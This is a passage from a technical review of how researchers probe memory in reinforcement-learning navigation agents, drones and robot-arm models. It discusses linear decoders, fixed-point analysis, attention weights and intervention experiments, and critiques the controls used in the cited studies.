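NAVER LABS Europe takes this as some evidence that the agent tracks its place in a plan made up of routes, and that its estimate reflects more than the next action. The timing of the sharp rise supports the second point. The robot had not yet gained anything, so the estimate must have reflected rewards some distance ahead.

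The evidence for a plan is weaker. The value function is trained to predict reward, and it can do so using regularities such as "leaving a dead end usually leads to progress". Its output would then rise at the right moment without representing any particular route. The robot's turn may also have caused the rise by changing the scan and the direction of travel, so the order of events does not show that the agent found a better plan and then turned.

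PPO uses the value estimate to guide learning, but the trained agent does not use it to choose actions. Like a decoder trained to predict future reward, the estimate can be accurate without affecting the route. Some agents compute it from a separate memory. The simulated drone of Conrad and colleagues has one 64-unit LSTM for the policy and another for the value function, so its value estimate would reveal little about the memory its policy uses to steer.

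To narrow this down, researchers could collect many cases in which the robot turns back and check whether the estimate usually rises before or after the turn. They could also block one of two doors at random and compare the estimates just before and just after the robot can sense the obstruction. A drop that depends on the length of the remaining detour would be better evidence that the value function takes routes into account.

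### When another controller steers

The researchers also compared the robot's decisions with those of a planner that has perfect information about the building, and coloured a map by the resulting scores. The agent often turned back at doors and narrow passages. They traced the problem to a software bumper, a safety program that slows or stops the robot when an obstacle is close. The simulator had not included the bumper properly, so the agent had never learned that something else could override its commands. After the researchers added the bumper to the training, the robot moved through such places more smoothly.

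Conrad and colleagues studied longer overrides, but only in simulation. Their drone receives the direction and distance of its destination for 5 steps and then loses them for 40, and it receives data on only the three nearest aircraft within 8 metres. With three other aircraft in the area, a policy without memory levelled off at a success rate of about 10%, short of the 75% it needed to advance to heavier traffic. The policy with an LSTM progressed to ten aircraft.

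Before fitting their linear decoders to the LSTM, they rescaled each fact to have a standard deviation of 1. They then defined the decoding score as

D = 1 − RMSE²

RMSE is the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake. Converting the scores back into errors makes them easier to interpret:

| Fact | Score | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | 0.91 | 0.30 |
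| Current position | 0.80–0.86 | 0.37–0.45 |
| Distance to nearest aircraft now | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Position and nearest distance 10 steps ago | 0.72–0.84 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Position and nearest distance 30 steps ago | 0.55–0.64 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Nearest distance 10 steps ahead | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Nearest distance 30 steps ahead | 0.69 | 0.56 |

If the drone's positions are spread evenly over the 20-metre area, their standard deviation is about 5.8 metres along each axis. A score of 0.80 to 0.86 then means a typical error of 2.2 to 2.6 metres per axis, which is fairly coarse for a drone that has to avoid other aircraft.

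The high score for the next action is unsurprising because the policy computes that action from the same units. The score for the current position is weak evidence of memory, since the drone observes its distances to the edges of the area at every step. Predicting the position 10 steps ago is also only a mild test of memory. The drone flies at 1.5 metres per second and takes ten steps per second, so its earlier position is at most 1.5 metres from its current one. Conrad and colleagues did not report an untrained control.

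The nearest distance 30 steps ahead is about as easy to decode from the memory as the present one, although the drone may fly 4.5 metres in that time. Conrad and colleagues take this to mean that the memory contains information about how an encounter is developing. It would be useful to compare this result with a baseline that predicts the distance from current positions and speeds, as with the robot's future positions.

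To find how much an override lowers these scores, Conrad and colleagues measured them 15 to 60 steps after the drone had regained control. The drop therefore describes how well the memory recovers, not what it held during the override.

They also compared the commands that the interrupted and uninterrupted networks produced from identical observations, to find which part of the LSTM carried the effect forward. The largest part of the difference came from the old content of the cell state, the vector c that an LSTM carries from step to step, and less came from the gates and the newly computed candidates. The drone was therefore still acting on information it had accumulated before it regained control.

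Drones that lost more decodable information tended to fly worse. Conrad and colleagues measured the share of flights that failed after an override although the matching uninterrupted flight had succeeded. It was 39% in the quarter of flights that lost the least information and 54% in the quarter that lost the most. The association remained after they accounted for how far the override had displaced the drone, its heading error and the distance to the nearest aircraft. This is still a correlation, and the transplant of an interrupted memory into an uninterrupted flight is better evidence that the memory itself does harm.

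The standard policy had this problem even though it had trained with overrides in up to half of its episodes. Conrad and colleagues then built three versions that also receive the action the policy had proposed and a signal showing whether another controller chose the last action. These versions retained more decodable information. In scheduled overrides, the later collision rate fell from 15% to between 4% and 6%, and the share of flights lost because of the override fell from 23% to between 7% and 14%.

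The real robot's different outcome may come from its bumper, which reacts to obstacles the robot can sense. An agent can therefore learn to expect the bumper's reactions as a regular part of how the robot moves. The drone's overrides in training were impossible to predict because they began at random times and came from several controllers. But the standard drone policy also did badly when overrides began because another aircraft had come close. In about 47% of all the paired flights, the drone failed with the override and succeeded without it. The policy had never trained with overrides that followed this rule, so the experiment does not show whether it could have learned to anticipate them.

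## Matching search strategies to memory dynamics: foraging and odour-tracking agents

An agent searching for something hidden has to change its behaviour as the search goes on. It may sweep across new ground, follow a trace, circle when the trace disappears, or return to a place where it found something before. Each of these is a strategy, like the wall-following of the blind agents or the Doom agent's habit of dealing with one item at a time. To explain a strategy, researchers first find where it starts and stops in a long trajectory, then look for a region or direction of the memory state that corresponds to it.

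### Dividing a trajectory into strategies

The simplest method is a fixed rule. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, trained agents to find the source of an odour and divided the agents' flights by the time since the agent last detected it. Other researchers can easily repeat such a rule, but it requires choosing thresholds, which Singh and colleagues did by eye.

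Clustering uses the data to set the boundaries between kinds of movement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured their foraging agents' step lengths and turning angles over seven-step windows and used a clustering algorithm to sort the movement into short-range, mid-range and long-range. They then used decision trees to find which circumstances, such as hunger or a nearby predator, best predicted when an agent would switch between them.

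A third option is to watch recordings and label them by hand. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) did this for the failed searches of agents that look for household objects.

How researchers label an agent's search strategies affects what a match between the labels and the memory state means. Suppose they label every step more than a second after the last odour as "lost", and the memory contains a timer that counts from the last odour. The "lost" steps will then occupy their own region of the memory state even if the agent moves no differently during them. Labels based only on movement avoid this problem, but they can still match the memory for an uninteresting reason, because different movements lead to different observations, which change the memory.

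### Principal components and fixed points

A memory state with hundreds of units is easier to study when most of its variation lies along a few directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions and ranks them by the share of variance each accounts for. Suppose a memory has two units, and four recorded states are (0.6, 0.6), (−0.6, −0.6), (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2). The units mostly rise and fall together, so the first principal component is the direction (1, 1), which accounts for 90% of the variance. The second is (1, −1), which accounts for the other 10%.

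A component with little variance can still control behaviour. If the policy turns left whenever unit 1 is larger than unit 2, the turn depends entirely on the second component.

PCA describes where the memory state goes but not what keeps it there. For that, researchers look for fixed points, which are memory states that stay put under constant input:

h* = f(h*, o)

Suppose the two units update as follows while the input stays constant:

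h₁′ = 0.75 h₁ + 0.25 h₂

h₂′ = 0.25 h₁ + 0.75 h₂

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The memory keeps the sum and gradually loses the difference, so it settles at (0.4, 0.4). Every state in which the two units have equal values is a fixed point, and together these states form a line attractor, which can store a quantity such as a position. If the sum also shrank, every starting state would end at (0, 0), a point attractor, and the memory would lose what it had stored. A memory can also settle into a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that it repeats indefinitely.

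Real networks are not linear, but a small deviation Δh from a fixed point changes approximately as

Δh_{t+1} ≈ J Δh_t

J is a matrix that gives the effect of each unit's present value on each unit's next value. Along certain directions, J multiplies the deviation by a single number λ, called an eigenvalue. If |λ| is below 1, the deviation shrinks to about 37% of its size in τ steps:

τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

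This time constant is about 1.4 steps for the difference in the table, where λ = 0.5. It would be about 10 steps for λ = 0.9 and about 100 steps for λ = 0.99.

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) found both kinds of attractor in one agent. The agent moves along a track at randomly varying speeds and earns a reward for stopping in a certain zone. In half the trials nothing marks the zone, so the agent must track its position by path integration. While it moves, a point attractor lies ahead of the position held in its memory. While it stands still without a reward, the fixed points form a line, and the memory keeps the position.

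Their agent also shows how much a low-dimensional summary can miss. The first four principal components were enough to track the agent's position, but the agent needed 15 to obtain more than 99% of its rewards, and more than 35 when the speeds differed from those in training. The sixth component accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, yet setting it to zero reduced performance by 93% in trials without a marked zone.

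### Foraging agents that explore and then return

In ForageWorld, the simulated world of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators in an arena that is new in every episode. Lakes never run dry, but the agent can use up the cows in one area, so it has to leave and come back later. The reward at each step depends on four levels:

R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

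Each sign is +1 when the level is above 5 and −1 when it is below. The agent receives 0.5 when all four levels are high, and 0.2 less for each one that is low. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only when all four are high, but by their formula it is also positive when only two or three are.

Although the reward has no term for exploration or memory, the trained agents began each episode with widening loops around their starting point, then switched to direct trips back to places where they had found food. An agent without recurrent memory got stuck in small loops. When the movements were grouped into clusters, short-range movement was most common near food, and mid-range movement often occurred when predators were present.

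To find out what guided the return trips, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents. The regression used a patch's history, measured 50 steps before the agent ate, to predict whether the agent would return to that patch. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows. The weights for these two measures had magnitudes of about 0.6 and 0.5, while all the others, including the weight for past encounters with predators, were below 0.1.

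These preferences explain only a little of the agents' behaviour. The published log-likelihood implies that the regression model gave the actual outcome a typical probability of about 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The regression also leaves out the distance to each patch. Fifty steps before a meal, the agent is within 50 steps of the food, and a patch it visited recently is likely to be close, so the preference for recently visited patches may partly be a preference for nearby ones.

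### Decoding past and future positions

The researchers then looked for memory and planning in the agent's 512 units. For each time offset Δt, they fitted a linear decoder to predict where the agent had been or would be:

p̂_{t+Δt} = A h_t + b

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted the decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. The decoders recovered the agent's allocentric position, measured from its starting point, better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. They could not recover its egocentric position, measured from its own body. The researchers take the allocentric result as evidence of long-range memory and planning.

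As with the real robot's future positions, smooth movement could produce much of this result. An agent that moves one cell per step in random directions is typically about 7 cells from where it started after 50 steps and 10 cells after 100. If its positions are spread evenly over the 96 by 96 arena, always guessing the centre typically gives an error of about 39 cells. A decoder that recovers only the current position would therefore predict past and future positions far better than this guess, even if the agent stored no record of its path and no plan. An agent that travels in straighter lines gets farther away, but its current heading helps to predict where it will be.

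Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not report a decoder that receives only the current position, so they did not fully control for how much that position alone can predict. They tested on the last quarter of each episode, which prevents the decoder from exploiting nearly identical neighbouring steps but does not address this problem. Their chance level is the agent's average displacement, which could mean two things. If it is the average distance covered in Δt steps, a decoder that beats it does better than guessing that the agent stays where it is. That would be a partial control, since it ignores heading and speed. If it is a fixed guess based on the average movement, a decoder could beat it just by recovering the current position.

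When the agent was trained without the additional objective of predicting its current position, decoders predicted its past and future positions no better than chance. This also suggests that the current position matters most. Training may have put the current position into memory, and the decoders may have derived the other positions from it.

The egocentric result fits this explanation too, and it does not rule out a plan. A memory that held a plan such as "turn left soon" should help to predict where the agent will be relative to its own body. But if the memory stores the plan in allocentric terms, the decoder would have to rotate it by the agent's heading to make that prediction, which a linear decoder cannot do in general.

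Decoders for the past and the future relied on many of the same units at short offsets but on increasingly different ones at longer offsets, which suggests that the memory contains more than the current position. The extra information could be just the agent's heading. Comparing these decoders with a baseline that receives only the current position, heading and speed would test this, as it would for the real robot.

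### Three behaviours in odour-tracking agents

Wind carries odour in separate puffs, so an agent may smell nothing even when it is on the right course. Singh and colleagues trained 14 agents that sense the odour at their current position and the wind relative to their body, then analysed the best five. The agents take 25 steps per second for up to 12 seconds, and their recurrent memory has 64 units.

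They separated three behaviours and found a different pattern in the memory state for each:

| Behaviour | Time since last odour | Movement | Pattern in the memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Under 0.5 seconds | Towards the source, either straight or weaving in and out of the plume | Funnel |
| Recovering | About 0.5 seconds | Large, irregular moves, mostly across the wind | No clear shape |
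| Lost | Usually over 1 second | Spirals or side-to-side movements, often with a slow drift | Loop, close to a limit cycle |

After the wind turned by 45 degrees, the agents still flew, on average, along the centre of the existing plume, at about 45 degrees to the new wind, rather than simply flying upwind.

Five to eight principal components held 90% of the variance in the 64 units. The memory activity encoded four variables:

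- the agent's heading relative to the ground
- the time since it last met odour
- a moving average of the odour concentration
- a moving average of how often it met odour

A linear fit captured the average concentration well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.86 to 0.92, and the average rate of encounters less well, at 0.51 to 0.71. The heading is a weaker test of memory than the other three, because in a constant wind the agent can work out its heading from the wind it currently feels. Only changing winds make this ambiguous.

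To test whether these variables matter for behaviour, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict the agent's actions. With only the current sensor readings, it was right 49–74% of the time, depending on the agent. Adding the four variables raised its accuracy to 67–84%, and the time since the last odour was always one of the two most useful inputs. The agents' actions therefore depend on the past in a way that these variables partly summarize. Like a decoder, the classifier does not show that the agents use the variables in this form.

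Singh and colleagues looked for fixed points and found none. They instead described the funnel and the loop as two regimes, which appeared in four of the five agents. In an earlier version of the study, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), they found, also in four of the five agents, that memory took longer to reach the "lost" regime after the agent left the plume than to reach the "tracking" regime after it entered. This delay would keep an agent from giving up on the plume during short gaps between puffs.

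The loop may be a result of the spiralling rather than its cause. As the agent spirals, it senses the wind from each side in turn, and this repeating input could drive the memory round a loop. Researchers could test this by holding the inputs constant and checking whether the memory keeps circling.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, attribute similar loops to feedback between an agent's memory and its observations. Their agents attempt the same maze repeatedly and carry their memory from one attempt to the next. Once an agent settles on a route, it receives the same sequence of observations each time, which draws its memory into a limit cycle. The memory then produces the actions that lead to the same observations again. On this account, the cycle arises from the interaction between the agent and the maze, so studying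 the network alone could miss it.

### How long an object-seeking agent's memory lasts

Fixed points were more useful to Ye and colleagues, whose agent searches unfamiliar scanned buildings for objects such as chairs. The agent has six separate GRU memories and combines them to choose an action. Each memory has its own additional training task. One task, coverage prediction, is to predict how many new 2.5-metre-wide blocks of the building the agent will enter over the next 16 steps. Doing this perfectly would require remembering every place the agent has visited.

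For each memory, the researchers sampled 50 fixed points, or points where the update was very small, and calculated the eigenvalues of J at each one. They defined the memory span as the number of eigenvalues with a time constant above 10 steps (|λ| above about 0.905). The memory trained on coverage prediction had the longest span, and this ranking was largely consistent across six versions of the agent. Most of the other training tasks led to a shorter span than training with no additional task.

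This analysis shows how long a small change to a memory can last, but not what the memory stores. It also assumes constant input, although the camera image changes at almost every step. Ye and colleagues had hoped to learn more from the layout of the fixed points, since a ring or a line can reveal what kind of quantity a network stores, but the memories had too many dimensions for them to classify the layout.

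They also watched 300 episodes and labelled the 125 failures. Some agents repeatedly circled the same places, while others saw the target, approached it and walked past. The researchers suggested that the circling agents had forgotten where they had been. Consistent with this, they used linear decoders and found little evidence that the agents' memories held the time spent in the current place, the identity of the room or the distance to the goal. But they did not test whether agents with a longer memory span circled less, so the link between the fixed points and circling remains a hypothesis.

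### Testing whether a subspace carries a strategy

A memory subspace that is active only during one strategy may merely accompany that strategy. To show that the subspace implements it, experimenters have to disturb the activity inside the subspace and see whether the strategy changes. As a control, they also have to apply a disturbance of the same size to a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Rodrigues and Kang used this kind of control on their puzzle-solving network.

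One way to disturb a subspace is to set the activity inside it to its average:

h′ = h − U Uᵀ (h − h̄)

Here the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and h̄ is the average memory state. As a control, experimenters replace U with k random perpendicular directions and repeat the test with many random choices.

Removing the leading principal components changes the memory state much more than removing an equal number of random directions, so it would probably do more damage whatever the components represent. In the odour-tracking agents, the first five to eight components hold 90% of the variance, while five random directions out of 64 hold about 8% on average. Adding random noise of equal strength inside each subspace is a fairer comparison. The effect should also be specific to the strategy. In these agents, for example, disturbing the subspace that contains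 the "lost" loop should disrupt the spiralling more than the tracking.

None of the three main studies reported this test. Both Simmons-Edler and colleagues and Ye and colleagues retrained agents without some of the additional objectives, which changes everything the agent learns. Singh and colleagues recorded the memory without disturbing it. The three studies' matches between strategies and memory are therefore patterns and decoding results, the two weakest grades of evidence.

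Li and colleagues came closest to the full test. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in the memory state that correlate as strongly as possible with features of the agent's route. They then took the memory state of an agent that had already settled on a good route, altered part of it and used it to start a new attempt:

| Memory at the start | Typical steps before the agent settles on a good route |
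|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 |
| Complete state from the earlier attempt | About 50 |
| Route-related directions kept, the others randomized | About 50 |
| Route-related directions randomized, the others kept | About 250 |

The route-related directions are therefore enough to preserve the advantage of the earlier attempt, and the other directions can't replace them. The experiment compared them with all the remaining directions rather than with a random subspace of equal size, but since randomizing all the remaining directions did no visible harm, randomizing a few of them probably wouldn't either. However, the researchers added the noise after rescaling the directions to equal variance, so the disturbances may have differed in size within the memory itself. The test also covers only knowledge of a particular route, not how the agent switches between strategies. *Embodied World Models Emerge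 from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* describes a similar experiment with an additional control in which the memory is set to zero.

Hawes and Nolan intervened more precisely by holding the first two principal components at the values they normally have at a chosen place on the track. The agent stopped everywhere along the track when the values came from the reward zone or just before it, and never stopped when they came from far from the zone. These two components can therefore control the decision to stop.

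The researchers also fixed components at zero one at a time, so each test removed the same number of dimensions, but none removed a random direction. To check that fixing the sixth component did not do damage by creating an abnormal memory state, they confirmed that the activity stayed within its usual range. When they increased all the recurrent weights by 10%, the activity left this range and the agent obtained only 12.8% of its rewards. They compared selected neurons with random ones, but did not report a comparison with random subspaces.

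## Agents that attend to stored observations

A recurrent agent compresses its past observations into a memory state of fixed size. Many newer navigation agents instead use a transformer, the type of network used in language models. A transformer keeps past observations as separate entries and recombines them at every step.

### Attention as memory

The network turns each stored observation i into two vectors, a key k_i and a value v_i. It turns the current observation into a third vector, the query q, and compares it with every key:

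w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

m = Σ_i w_i v_i

Here d is the length of the vectors. The attention weights w_i are positive and add up to 1, so m is a weighted average of the values. The network uses m to compute the action. Real networks split each image into many entries and repeat the calculation over several layers.

Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* that a recurrent memory keeps or discards information before anyone knows which decisions will depend on it. A transformer can postpone that choice, because the observation of a key the agent passed 200 steps ago is still stored in full. However, the store grows with every step, and so does the computation needed to search it. Most agents therefore limit their context, the set of observations they can attend to, and lose whatever falls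 outside it.

Every stored frame has a known time and picture. The attention weights suggest which frames the agent used, but a high weight does not necessarily mean that a frame changed the action. Suppose an agent at a fork has three stored frames. Each frame's value is positive if it favors turning left and negative if it favors turning right, and the agent turns left if the weighted sum is positive.

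| Stored frame | Weight | Push | Weight × push | Sum without this frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank corridor wall | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Open door on the left | 0.20 | +2 | +0.40 | −0.13 |
| Window on the right | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.44 |

The sum is 0.30, so the agent turns left. Removing the corridor wall, which has 70% of the weight, does not change the turn, but removing the door, which has only 20%, reverses it. In the last column, the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

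When attention layers are stacked, each entry contains information from the others after the first layer, so a high weight on one frame in a later layer may pick up information that came from a different frame. A plot of attention weights, like a saliency map, therefore may not show which frames affect the action. Testing whether a frame matters requires removing or replacing it and measuring how the action changes.

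### An audit of visual history in robot-arm models

Liao and Cao (2026) ran such tests in *Present but Not Remembered*, a July audit of vision-language-action models, networks that turn images and instructions into robot actions. They studied two sizes of Octo, a 2024 model with 27 or 93 million parameters, and CronusVLA, which has half a billion. They used 250 pairs of successive frames from BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of robot arms handling objects. The data included no navigation, and no robot carried out the actions. For Octo, "history" means only the frame before the current one.

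Liao and Cao tested whether the models encode the past by fitting linear decoders to predict the previous frame from the activity at its positions in the network. They then fitted decoders for only the part of the previous frame that could not be predicted from the current frame. The table gives the decoders' R² scores, where 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Model | Previous frame | Part not predictable from the current frame |
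|---|---|---|
| Octo-Small | 0.389 | 0.019 |
| Octo-Base | 0.362 | 0.015 |
| CronusVLA | 0.142 | −0.011 |

Liao and Cao conclude that the stored history almost entirely duplicates the present. This is plausible for a robot arm that moves little between frames, but the decoders were coarse. In Octo, they received only averages and maxima over all image patches, which discards most of the information about where things are. Whatever is unique to the previous frame probably lies in small details, such as how far the gripper has moved, which would be lost first. Liao and Cao acknowledge that the models might store something more abstract, such as progress on the task.

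To test whether history affects the action, they replaced the activity at the previous frame's positions with activity from another episode, one layer at a time. Octo generates actions by a partly random process, so they subtracted the shift that occurs when a frame's activity is replaced with itself. They ran the test with the current frame intact and with it blacked out:

| Layer of Octo-Small | Shift in action, current frame intact | Shift in action, current frame black |
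|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Liao and Cao describe this as fallback use, in which history affects the action only when the current frame is almost completely lost. Their results support the weaker claim that history affects the action more when the current frame is lost. Replacing the previous frame at the first layer shifted the action considerably even when the current frame was clear, and blacking out the current frame increased the shift by about a third. Blurring the current frame or covering part of it produced no significant increase, and only 3 of the 250 pairs contained anything like a natural obstruction.

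They also say that the network cuts its dependence on history by layer 6. But a replacement at layer 6 can change only what later layers take from the history, and the part of the network that computes the action may already have copied what it needs by then. The fall towards zero therefore shows where the network stops reading the history, not that it ignores the past. In a second test, which blocked attention to the history at one layer at a time, the extra effect of a black frame also dropped sharply at layer 6, though not to zero.

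CronusVLA showed the opposite pattern. It condenses each past frame into a single vector that feeds the part computing the action. Replacing this history shifted the action by 0.050 when the current frame was intact and by 0.036 when it was black. Liao and Cao call this "standing use". The two architectures can be compared on whether blacking out the current frame raises or lowers the shift, but not on the shift's size.

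The two models also differed in how they responded to steering. When the current frame was blacked out, restoring the activity from Octo's clear view of the previous frame did not bring its action closer to normal. In CronusVLA, inserting another episode's history moved the action towards that episode's action, by 0.167 more than in a random comparison. Liao and Cao conclude that history can steer a model with standing use but not one with fallback use. However, a similar test on Octo gave a small positive result of 0.069 against a different baseline, so the contrast is partly one of degree. The models also differ in size, training and where they store the past, and two examples are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

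These results may not transfer to navigation. A camera over a table shows most of what the arm needs at every moment, while a navigation agent often has to act on something that went out of view long ago.

### When a navigator's history helps and harms

*MOON* (2026) reports similar interventions on NaVIDA, NaVILA, StreamVLN and Uni-NaVid, four navigation models that follow written directions through scanned buildings in the R2R-CE benchmark. The researchers ran each model twice from the same point in an episode, once with its visual history and once with only the instruction and the current image. They counted an agent as off route when it was more than 2 metres from the path the directions describe.

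| Where the history was cleared | Success with history | Success after clearing |
|---|---|---|
| On route | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| On leaving the route | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| At least 10 steps later | 13.1% | 26.3% |

Visual history therefore affects what these agents do, and its effect reverses when they leave the route. Misleading images from the wrong corridor seem to explain only part of this reversal, since removing just the images from after the agent left the route raised success only from 13.1% to 16.3%.

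The researchers got a clearer answer by replacing the contents of the history. Off route, agents scored 13.2 percentage points lower with the full history than with a cleared one. The drop was still 13.0 points when the images were shuffled and 12.5 points when they were replaced with images from another scene. With random noise of the same length, it was 7.7 points. On route, shuffling or substituting the images lowered every model's success, so the contents do matter there.

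The harm seems to come from a tendency to keep going. The researchers examined cases where the agent had just left the route with a forward step. A planner that knows the shortest path would continue without turning in 2% of these cases. The models continued in 48% of them with their history and in 11% without it. The researchers suggest that the models learned this from expert demonstrations, in which a long history usually accompanies a correct route, so the mere presence and length of a history made them more likely to continue.

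Based on this explanation, the researchers trained a detector to predict when an agent is off route and used it to clear the history of a fifth model, which raised success from 63.8% to 65.6%. Adding a policy trained to recover from such situations raised it to 69.0%. Clearing the history equally often but at random moments lowered success from 63.8% to 58.2%. Clearing does not help every agent, since erasing the memory of Conrad and colleagues' simulated drone after an interruption led to more collisions.

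### A cue kept in timing or route

Some agents act on an observation that is no longer in their context. Strauss and colleagues found two examples in October 2026, in a small simulated maze called MiniGrid-Memory. An agent in this maze sees only a 3-by-3 block of cells at a time. It passes a cue, either a key or a circle, and must later choose the matching object at a fork.

The researchers tested a retrieval method that moves a pointer through an archive of past observations and brings some of them back into the context. For comparison, they trained an agent without retrieval that could attend to only the last few observations. The cue had long dropped out of this agent's context by the time it reached the fork, but it still solved the task. It needed 1.38 million training steps to reach the performance that the retrieval agent reached in 0.59 million.

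With a context of five observations, the agent waited for a number of steps that depended on the cue. Transformers usually receive a code for the time of each observation, so the agent could recover the cue from its time of arrival. An invented example with a corridor of 12 steps shows how this works:

| Cue | Steps waited | Arrival at the fork | Last five images | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0 | Step 12 | Corridor, then fork | Key |
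| Circle | 3 | Step 15 | Corridor, then fork | Circle |

The researchers then removed all codes for time and position and shortened the context to three observations. The agent now followed a path that depended on the cue, turning to the right and back every two steps. Each turn produced a new image that distinguished the two cues before the previous such image dropped out of the context.

In both cases, the network's actions encode the cue in the delay or the path, so the network only has to read it from a later observation.

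An analysis of internal activity alone would miss such a memory. At the fork, the waiting agent's stored images would not include the cue, and its attention weights would fall only on views of a corridor. A decoder might still recover the cue from the code for the time step, but this could wrongly suggest that the network had kept a record of the cue since the start. Replaying a fixed path, as iSEE does, would destroy the memory, because the agent would arrive at the same time whichever cue it had passed.

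Intervening on behaviour is a better test. If experimenters delayed the example agent by three steps after it passed the key, it should arrive at step 15 and choose the circle. For the turning agent, they could block the turns or force the pattern for the other cue. Strauss and colleagues describe their study as work in progress, and their evidence for the two strategies is videos of episodes.

### Memory that people can read

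Some navigators are built around pretrained language models that also accept images. Their memory often consists of maps, written summaries or labelled pictures, so researchers can read it without a decoder, but they still have to test whether the model uses it.

In Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, one model writes summaries of what the camera has shown, and another chooses where to go. The system has three memories. A task memory holds the instruction, divided into subgoals, and marks the current one. A temporal memory holds the last eight images and summaries of earlier ones, each tied to a stretch of the route. A spatial memory holds an occupancy map, the path so far and the current target. The researchers removed two of these without retraining the models:

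| Memory | Success | Came within range of the goal | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.3% | 32.8% | 16.9 m |
| No summaries of earlier images | 19.0% | 47.5% | 39.1 m |
| No map | 20.5% | 34.5% | not compared here |
| Neither | 18.5% | 49.2% | not compared here |

Without the summaries, the agent came within range of the goal more often but stopped there less often. It succeeded on 40% of these visits, compared with 80% for the complete system. The summaries therefore seem to help the agent judge its progress and when to stop, although an agent that wanders for 39 metres will also pass more places by chance. Removing the map also removed the agent's ability to plan a path round obstacles, so the resulting drop does not show that the language model itself uses the map. The two losses also overlap, since removing both memories lowered performance little more than removing the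 summaries alone.

The form of a memory can matter as much as its contents. In *MarvisNav*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave the same object-seeking navigator its record of explored places in several forms. At each junction, the navigator uses a language model to choose among routes marked with letters on the camera image.

| Form of the record | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 71.9% |
| Written list of the last ten places visited | 73.6% |
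| Explored routes removed after the model has scored them | 74.3% |
| Explored routes removed before the model scores them | 75.0% |
| Separate markers on visited places in the image | 76.5% |
| Each route coloured by whether unexplored space remains nearby | 81.2% |

In one scene, Wang and colleagues asked a model to rate each route from 0 to 10. Given a written history, it rated a route that the agent had already explored at 2.30 on average and an unvisited one at 1.67. When the information was marked on the routes themselves, the explored one scored 0. The model did not reliably connect the written history with the routes in the picture. The last row of the table does not isolate the effect of form, because the colours also show whether a visited junction may still lead to an unexplored room, which the visited markers leave out.

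Other systems show that a stored history can add little by itself. In *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation*, a 2026 study of city navigation, adding history alone raised success only from 78.31% to 78.70%. Gains were larger when the memory also included an intermediate goal that was updated along the way. *NavProbe* (2026) found that retrieving selected entries worked better than supplying the full history. The same issue arises with memories that people cannot read. In *ActMem* (2026), which tests robots on manipulation tasks, removing past observations cut success from 52.3% to 17.7%. But success was only 38.8% when the part of the model that computes the actions attended directly to the whole history, well below the result when another part condensed it first.

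### Tagging frames with space and time

*Embodied-Navigator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines stored images with explicit tags. Its system, TAMP-Nav, keeps full images only from steps where the model stopped to reason, such as at junctions and doorways, along with a note on the model's progress. For the steps in between, it keeps only a tag that encodes the time and the agent's position and heading.

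They tested the memory on 5,927 long routes, each more than 12.5 metres:

| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| Images sampled at even intervals | 40.5% |
| Full history | 42.4% |
| Selected images without tags | 45.6% |
| Selected images with tags | 49.8% |

Removing the tags lowered success from 49.8% to 45.6%, or about 250 fewer successful routes. With so many routes tested, the choice of episodes is unlikely to explain a difference this large. On the complete R2R-CE test set, which includes shorter routes, the drop was smaller, from 66.2% to 63.6%. The gap also widened on the longest routes, as expected if the tags help the agent keep track of where it has been.

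The comparison does not show which part of the tag matters. Giving each image another image's time, while keeping its own position and heading, would test the effect of time alone. Feng and colleagues also started every version from the same pretrained model, which suggests that they trained each one separately. If so, the drop measures how much worse an agent does when it is trained without tags, and an agent trained with tags might do much worse than that if they were removed after training.

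The name "full history" is also misleading on long routes. All versions had the same input size limit, and once a route exceeded it, this version kept only the most recent images. Feng and colleagues attribute its poor result to attention spread over too many images, but the loss of the early images could explain it just as well.

Deleting an entry from any of these stores also shortens the input, and *MOON* shows that the length of a history can change an agent's behaviour regardless of what the history contains. A better control replaces the entry with one of equal length from another episode. Researchers can also write a false entry, for example by marking an unexplored room as explored. If the agent then passes the room without entering, even though the room looks promising, the false entry has affected its choice.
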